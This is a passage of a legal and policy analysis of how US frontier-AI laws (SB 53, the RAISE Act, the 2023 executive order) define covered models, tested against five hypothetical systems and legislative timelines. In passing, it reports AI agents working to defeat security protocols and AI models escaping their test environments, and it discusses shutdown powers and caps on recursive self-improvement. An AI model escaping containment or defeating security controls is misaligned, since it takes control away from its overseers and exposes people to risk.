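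The department's online form for the public consultation had a section for each of the same three terms and a space for optional input. The department would review only comments received before 1 June 2026. Someone who wanted to question the broad-data condition could have done so in the optional space or under "frontier model". The privacy notice allowed the department to publish every response with the sender's name, which would let readers see whether anyone had questioned the condition.

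### Two reports in November 2026

The Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote, published on 10 November, treats SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies disclose how they manage risks, government bodies check their claims, and lawmakers use the findings. The report asks which companies the policy should cover and warns that early implementation choices will shape for years how California manages risks.

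On this account of the law, a gap in the definition both lets a model escape a duty and limits what officials learn, because a company outside the definition does not have to send the state anything. The state would receive plenty of evidence about large general models but very little about whether other systems had become just as dangerous. California could reduce this problem by asking for a short notice from developers of unusual systems that show serious cyber or biological abilities, even if the main duties did not apply to them.

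The Government Operations Agency's *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* followed eight days later. Newsom had commissioned it in September through *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), which cites apparent attempts to use AI to create biological weapons and AI agents that worked to defeat security protocols. In *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, Moses (2026) lists the subjects on which Newsom wanted recommendations: mandatory independent verification, embedded auditors, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. The list does not include a new definition of the models to cover.

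The recommendations nevertheless differ in the coverage they imply. The Governor of California's announcement calls for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, that would remove the compute threshold and the foundation model conditions for those standards, so no powerful system would be exempt because of how it was trained. The standards would also apply to a company that trains a small model to sort invoices. Independent testing at every stage of such a project would make little sense, so legislators would have to set lighter standards for low-risk systems or restore a threshold.

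The proposed shutdown power applies to "dangerous" models. An emergency power can work without a definition based on training, because officials can identify the model by what it is doing. It could apply to a system of any size or design, if someone noticed the danger in time. But "dangerous" is too vague to determine who must prepare a shutdown procedure, because developers need to know before an emergency whether that requirement applies to them.

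The state would also gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the announcement describes as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. This description identifies a model by how it was made, so it is a method element, but it does not depend on pretraining. The successor could learn from internet text, from simulated practice or in some untried way. If an engineer approved a design that a model had produced almost entirely by itself, the company could argue that this counts as human input and the cap does not apply. Legislators would have to specify how much human involvement is enough to avoid the cap. The phrase "generally uses self-supervision" in the 2023 order raises a similar question of degree.

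Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due at about the same time, so the legislature could consider new duties and definitions together. Moses notes that California bills ordinarily take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent. Without that vote, a definition passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, when the department's second set of recommendations is due.

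## December 2026: the definitions applied to systems trained in other ways

The definitions in the 2023 executive order and the California and New York bills draw on eight elements. In the table, "3(k)" marks the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, and "4.2(b)" marks its separate reporting test.

| Element and kind | Executive order (2023) | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act as passed (2025) | RAISE Act as amended (2026) |
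|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad data (method) | Required, 3(k) | None | Required | None | Required |
| Self-supervision (method) | "Generally uses", 3(k) | None | None | None | None |
| Parameters (scale) | At least tens of billions, 3(k) | None | None | None | None |
| Training compute (scale) | Over 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data, 4.2(b) | Over 10^26, or 3 × 10^25 to fine-tune a covered model | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
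| Cost (scale) | None | Over $100 million, or $10 million for fine-tuning | None | Over $100 million, or $5 million for distillation | None |
| Distillation (method) | None | None | None | A separate way to qualify | None |
| Generality (capability, and in SB 53 also the maker's purpose) | Wide range of contexts, 3(k) | None | Designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks | None | Same as SB 53 |
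| Dangerous capability (capability) | Required, 3(k) | None | None | None | None |

Illinois's law and the July 2026 version of the federal FRONTIER Act closely follow SB 53, so most of the analysis of SB 53 below also applies to them. Executive Order 14409 tests only hacking ability, so it could cover any of the five systems below that did well enough on the government's benchmark.

The five systems are hypothetical, though recent research comes close to some of them. Their estimated costs use the earlier illustrative figures of $2 per chip-hour and 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip.

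### A language model that is not a transformer

A developer could pretrain a language model on the usual mix of internet text with 2 × 10^26 operations without using a transformer. One alternative is a state-space model, which processes text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size, whereas a transformer looks back over all the earlier tokens. Some of IBM's Granite 4.0 models of October 2025 are built mostly from state-space layers. Another alternative is a diffusion model, which starts from noise or blanks and refines a whole passage over several rounds. Google DeepMind showed an experimental one, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025.

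All the texts apply to this model as they would to a transformer. It learns from broad data by self-supervision, because the training text supplies the missing words whether the model predicts the next one or fills in blanks. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would have about 1.3 trillion parameters. The best ratio may differ for a new architecture, but the order's minimum is so far below 1.3 trillion that the difference hardly matters. The training run would cost about $278 million. Section 3(k) would also require dangerous ability, as it does for any model.

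A new architecture can still affect coverage by making training more efficient. If the 48% saving that Huang and colleagues found in small models held at the frontier, it would reduce a training run of 1.9 × 10^26 operations to about 9.9 × 10^25, just under the threshold, but a run of 2 × 10^26 would still be over it, at 1.04 × 10^26. Better training data could have the same effect.

### An agent trained only in simulation

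A much harder case would be an agent that learns entirely by reinforcement learning, using 3 × 10^26 operations. It practises on thousands of simulated office networks, software projects and machines, and never sees text that a person wrote. DeepMind's MuZero, an early, small-scale example of this approach, learned Go, chess, shogi and dozens of Atari games by playing them, without the rules programmed into its planning. No publicly documented agent of this kind has used close to 10^26 operations.

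The agent meets the tests that depend only on computing operations and cost, since its training run would cost about $417 million, well above the $100 million threshold in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act.

Section 3(k) probably doesn't cover a system trained by reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning is not self-supervision. But some agents also learn to predict what they will observe next. This is self-supervision in the ordinary technical sense, because the simulation supplies the correct answer, just as the next word does in text. An agent trained largely this way could satisfy "generally uses self-supervision" without any language data, and its developer would then have to argue about whether the data were broad.

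It is also unclear whether the simulator's operations count toward the threshold. The simulator works out how a network or machine responds to each action, and this may take much of the computing. If it used 2.2 × 10^26 of the 3 × 10^26 operations, the agent would account for only 8 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. Erben and colleagues would count AlphaGo Zero's search as training compute because the examples it produces depend on the model's current state. The same reasoning applies to a simulator that responds to the agent's actions. SB 53's phrase "computing for the original training run" seems broad enough to include a simulator's operations, but none of the texts mentions simulators.

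### The two readings of "a broad data set"

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act cover the agent only if its makers trained it on "a broad data set". The question of whether they did may come up first in New York. From 1 January 2027, the New York State Senate's amended text bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. A company with revenue above $500 million would therefore have to decide, before anything had gone wrong, whether its agent was a foundation model. If it didn't file and the state sought a penalty, it would naturally argue that the agent wasn't trained on a broad data set.

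A court that followed the statute's purpose might count the agent's experience as data. The opening findings of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) describe a need to "track the frontier" of AI research and to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems, including hacking and loss of control. An agent trained with 3 × 10^26 operations to act inside computer networks fits that description well, and it would be odd for the law to cover a chatbot of similar size but not the agent.

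Earlier uses of the word "data" also give this reading some support. The White House order defined machine learning as techniques that improve performance at a task "based on data", which would leave out reinforcement learning if experience were not data. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) defined fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights "by exposing it to additional data". If that excluded reinforcement learning, a developer could have avoided the bill's fine-tuning provisions by using that method. A revoked order and a vetoed bill are weak evidence of what a later statute means, but they suggest that drafters used the word loosely.

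Technical usage only partly supports the state's case. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) lists reinforcement-learning systems such as MuZero as examples of general-purpose AI, alongside GPT-3. This helps the state show that experts count such systems as general, but not that the systems learned from a broad data set. Brookings says that frontier models are "not limited to large language models", but in the same sentence describes them as trained on vast datasets.

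The strict reading rests mainly on the structure of the definition. Besides training on a broad data set, SB 53 requires that a foundation model be designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. An agent that meets those two conditions will nearly always have had varied experience. If varied experience counted as a broad data set, the data condition would exclude almost no system that meets the other two, and courts prefer readings that give each condition some effect.

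The counting rule supports the same reading. It mentions reinforcement learning only among the later changes a developer makes to "a preceding foundation model", meaning a model that has already met the broad-data condition. Developers make language models in that order, with broad data first and reinforcement learning afterwards, but the agent has no preceding foundation model.

A company could also argue that "foundation model" is a term of art. *Brain Imaging Foundation Models, Are We There Yet?* (2025), a review of medical models, summarises the Stanford criteria as massive and diverse datasets, self-supervised or unsupervised training, and adaptability. But SB 53 left out self-supervision, and if the legislature departed from the academic meaning there, a court has less reason to read the rest of that meaning into the statute.

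Finally, the company could argue that any extension of the definition should be left to the legislature. In SB 53's findings, lawmakers anticipated further legislation, and they also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the bill's scope by regulation, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted. Both facts suggest that they wanted to decide the scope themselves. A court might also hesitate to penalise a company under a definition that didn't clearly apply to it.

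New York's text offers slightly less support for each side. Its findings repeat most of California's but omit the sentence about tracking the frontier and the one about future legislation.

The inclusive reading seems somewhat stronger for this agent. SB 53 doesn't define "data set" or specify who must produce one, and thousands of unrelated tasks are broad in any ordinary sense. But the structural arguments against this reading are good, and a careful judge could reject it. If an agent had practised only on breaking into networks, the state would probably lose on either reading, because the agent's data would be narrow even if experience counts as data.

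### A small model with a large inference budget

Training a model with 3 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^23 operations and costs about $250,000. Suppose its developer then gets very strong results by letting it work on each problem for a billion tokens.

Research makes this somewhat plausible, at least for narrow tasks. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, described a network with only 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its own answer. It solved about 45% of the visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI-1 reasoning test, more than several large language models of the time. But it was trained only on puzzles, so the result doesn't show that a tiny network could become broadly capable this way.

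None of the general tests covers the 3-billion-parameter model. It falls below the order's parameter floor, and its training compute is about 1/550 of the 10^26 threshold. Distilling it from a covered model would not have brought it under the original RAISE Act, because $250,000 is far below the $5 million that the distillation route required. Only the order's biological threshold could have covered it, and only if most of its training data had been biological sequences.

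Counting inference for each problem would not help much. If each problem takes a billion tokens, or about 6 × 10^18 operations, the model would have to work on nearly 17 million problems to use 10^26 operations. A user who needed to solve one dangerous problem would use a tiny fraction of that.

Some systems adjust their weights during inference to solve one problem and then discard the changes. That is fine-tuning in the technical sense. But each adjusted copy starts from the same base, so the natural way to count is to add only one problem's operations to the original 1.8 × 10^23, which would barely change the total. If the system kept the changes, the operations would accumulate from one problem to the next.

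### A system that keeps learning in use

Consider a system that a company trains with 4 × 10^25 operations and releases on 1 January 2027. It continues to learn from its work, using another 5 × 10^24 operations a month:

| Date | Total operations | Frontier model under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 4 × 10^25 | No |
| 1 July 2027 | 7 × 10^25 | No |
| 1 January 2028 | Exactly 10^26 | No, because the total must be greater than 10^26 |
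| First update after that | Just over 10^26 | Yes |
| 1 January 2029 | 1.6 × 10^26 | Yes |

This assumes that all the later learning counts. SB 53 counts "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", and the company might argue that a nightly update of about 1.7 × 10^23 operations is too small to be material. That argument is weak because it would let a developer exclude any amount of training by dividing it into small enough pieces. The company would have a stronger argument if the system stored what it learned in an external memory and left its weights unchanged, because it would then perform few training operations that could be counted.

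SB 53's definition of a frontier developer counts computing power that a company intends to use, so the company may qualify as one when training begins, long before the system is a frontier model. Two companies with identical systems but different plans could therefore differ in legal status for a year or more. Most duties concern frontier models that already exist, which limits the effect of this difference.

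The deadline for the company's report on the model is less clear. SB 53 requires a report before or at the same time as "deploying a new frontier model", and defines deploying as making a frontier model available to a third party. Here, customers have already had the system for a year when it crosses the threshold. On one reading, the report is due at that point, because the company is making a frontier model available for the first time. On the other, deployment is a single event that took place in January 2027, before the system became a frontier model, so no report would be due until the company released a "substantially modified version".

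The first view is better because the statutory definition uses "make available", which can describe a continuing act, and because the second view would let a company avoid the first report by releasing a system early and training it later. The company can also predict the date months ahead, so it would have time to write the report.

Whether the company must report again depends on which earlier version it compares the system with. Each night's update adds less than 0.2% to the total, but by January 2029 the total is 60% higher than when the system became a frontier model, which is probably a substantial change. The sensible comparison is with the last version the company reported on, but the statute doesn't specify which version to use.

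New York's filing duty avoids this difficulty. It applies to a large frontier developer that "operates" a frontier model, and operating is an ongoing activity, so the company would need to have filed by the time the system crossed the threshold.

The older texts work less well for this system. SB 1047 imposed its main duties before initial training, which would have ended at least a year before the system qualified. New York's original RAISE Act measured cost by the "final training run". If that means all the training together, the cost at the threshold is about $139 million and the system qualifies. If it means only the latest month, the cost is about $7 million, and the system would never qualify, however long it kept learning.

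*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a real system built by continual learning, though in planned stages and not during use. A team at Thomson Reuters further trained Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B for legal, tax and journalistic work, while trying to preserve its other abilities. Its average score across the team's tests rose from 73.0 to 78.5, a point below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but its coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9. The final run took three weeks and cost under $450,000.

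The team never used more than 368 chips at once. Even if all of them had run for the full three weeks at 10^15 useful operations per second, the run would have taken about 7 × 10^23 operations, or 1/150 of the 10^26 threshold. Counting Alibaba's original training would not bring the total to the threshold either. Qwen3.5-397B has 17 billion active parameters, so pretraining it with 10^26 operations would have taken nearly 1,000 trillion tokens, far more than any developer is known to have used. The model therefore falls below the threshold whether or not a fine-tuning company must count someone else's operations, the question Curl raised with his example of Airbnb.

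In a footnote to the California Report, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that rules would need to address "more continual approaches to model development" and models that others have modified. SB 53 partly does this by counting later training toward the compute total, but its reporting rule still assumes a model launch.

### Analogue and optical hardware

The last case differs from ordinary pretraining only in its hardware. A hypothetical developer pretrains a language model on broad data but does most of the arithmetic with electric currents or light instead of digital numbers. In one analogue design, each weight is the conductance of a component. Applying a voltage produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents that meet in a wire add up. The circuit therefore multiplies and adds without representing the intermediate results as numbers.

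Most of the texts count "integer or floating-point operations". The White House order defined an integer operation as a mathematical operation or assignment involving only whole numbers, and a floating-point operation as one involving numbers in the usual digital format for fractions. A current flowing through a component fits neither definition. SB 53 uses the same phrase but does not define it.

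Multiplying a list of n numbers by an n-by-n table of weights takes about 2n² digital operations. An analogue circuit would need n conversions to put the numbers in and n to read the results out. For n = 1,000, that is 2,000 conversions instead of 2 million operations. If only the digital steps count, a run that does the work of 10^28 digital operations might count as roughly 10^25, which is below the threshold. Some steps, such as updating the weights, might remain digital and would add to that figure.

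A regulator could answer that the law sets "a quantity of computing power" and uses operations only as the unit, so the developer must work out how many digital operations would do the same job, much as an electric motor is rated in horsepower. This reading fits the purpose of the laws, and a court would probably accept it for a design that carries out recognisable multiplications and additions.

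Counting operations is less workable for some experimental computers, which let a physical system settle into a state that represents the answer, with no separate steps that correspond to arithmetic. Simulating the physics exactly on a digital computer might take an enormous number of operations, but that count would be useless for applying the threshold, since simulating a cup of coffee in full detail would also exceed 10^26 operations. A regulator would have to count the steps of a comparable digital method, and experts could disagree about which method is comparable.

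The original RAISE Act had better wording for this case. It counted "computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)", which listed the two digital kinds only as examples, so an analogue multiplication could also qualify. The amendment replaced this wording with California's phrase. The original act's cost condition would still have been hard to apply to a machine with no published cloud price.

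The question is unlikely to matter soon. Microsoft researchers described an analogue optical computer in *Nature* in September 2025, but they used it to solve optimisation problems and to run inference on small models they had trained digitally.

### Which changes disturb coverage most

The table summarizes how each text applies to the five systems. "If dangerous" means section 3(k) would also require the model to perform well at dangerous tasks.

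| System | Order, 3(k) | Order, 4.2(b) | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, not a transformer | Yes, if dangerous | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent trained in simulation | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Small model, heavy inference | No | No | No | No | No |
| System that keeps learning | Yes, if dangerous and large | After a year, if stages add up | After a year, too late for its main duties | Depends on "final training run" | After a year |
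| Language model on analogue hardware | Yes, if dangerous | Disputed | Disputed | Probably, if it has a measurable cost | Disputed |

Shifting compute from training to inference affects coverage most. It puts a capable model unambiguously outside every definition in the table, and developers have already moved some way in this direction. Few of them have strong general models as small as the one imagined here, but a partial shift also makes a model harder to cover, for example when using more inference halves the training compute it needs.

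A change of training method can exclude a system of any size, but only under definitions that require broad data or self-supervision. Every state frontier law that applies now or will apply from January 2027 has such a definition. No amount of inference has the same effect. Learning during use is a change of method with a smaller effect. It mostly delays coverage and makes the date of the first report uncertain.

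Analogue hardware could in principle disrupt the definitions more than a new training method could, because it would make every count of digital operations uncertain. It ranks lower because courts have a reasonable way to convert the units, and because nobody is close to training a leading model on analogue machines. It would rank higher if analogue training became practical, especially if it used physical processes with no obvious digital equivalent.

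Architecture has the least effect on whether the definitions cover a model. It does not affect whether the model meets any of the method elements, and it changes the operations count only by making training more or less efficient.

### Whether legislatures can amend in time

One could reply that lawmakers don't need to anticipate every kind of system, because they can change a definition when it stops working. The law firm Orrick describes SB 53 as "designed to evolve". Hasty rules may also entrench ineffective policies, according to the Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote, though delay may leave the public exposed to serious risks. A 2025 definition that tried to cover analogue computers might well have been a bad one.

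The record gives some idea of how long amendments take. The New York dates come from Open States, which tracks legislation, and from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley.

| Text | Introduced | Governor's decision | In force | Time from introduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 7 February 2024 | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Never | 235 days to the veto |
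| SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | Signed 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 359 days |
| RAISE Act as passed | 27 March 2025 | Signed 19 December 2025 | Soon replaced | 267 days to signing |
| RAISE Act amendment | 6 January 2026 | Signed 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 360 days |

Both texts that lasted took effect almost exactly a year after introduction. Counting from each state's first attempt, the process took nearly 23 months in California and 21 in New York. New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act in 77 days, but the bill didn't reach the governor for another 180.

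Some parts of the process can go much faster. New York replaced its whole definition in 80 days, although the governor and legislative leaders had settled the terms beforehand. Hashim and colleagues argue in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that it is premature to give up on legislation even if AI soon begins to improve itself. They report that about four months after the FRONTIER Act was introduced, Representative Trahan released an updated version that added a category of catastrophic risk from such self-improvement. Executive action can also be quick. The Commerce Department sent its first survey 88 days after the 2023 order.

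A year is still long compared with how fast developers work. Chen and colleagues took three months to go from their first experiments with Qwen3.5-397B to finished models. If a legislature started work only after a new kind of system appeared, a developer could build several successors before the amended definition took effect. The courts are unlikely to settle unclear terms quickly, and Curl expects that relying on them would bring conflicting rulings and years of uncertainty.

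Amending the law is therefore a good way to deal with new hardware, because a chip that could train leading models would take years to develop and manufacture, and lawmakers would know about it in advance. It is a reasonable way to deal with learning in use, where the main defects are in the timing of reports. It works less well for an agent trained in simulation, because a company could train one privately in a few months and might have no duty to tell anyone.

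Speed is only one obstacle. By the time California enacted SB 53, lawmakers had known about reasoning models for a year, and the governor's experts had warned against relying on training compute alone. The legislature included reinforcement learning in the compute count but kept the threshold at 10^26. New York's quickest change replaced its definition with California's and dropped the clause on distillation, even though developers were already selling distilled models. California's experience with shutdown powers is similar. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the governor's September order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years before. He issued the order only after a series of incidents in which AI models escaped their test environments.

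From January 2028, New York's new AI office must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report that includes any "recommended updates to this article". Unlike California's review, which is limited to a list of terms, the report can cover any part of the article, so the office could recommend changing the definition of "foundation model".
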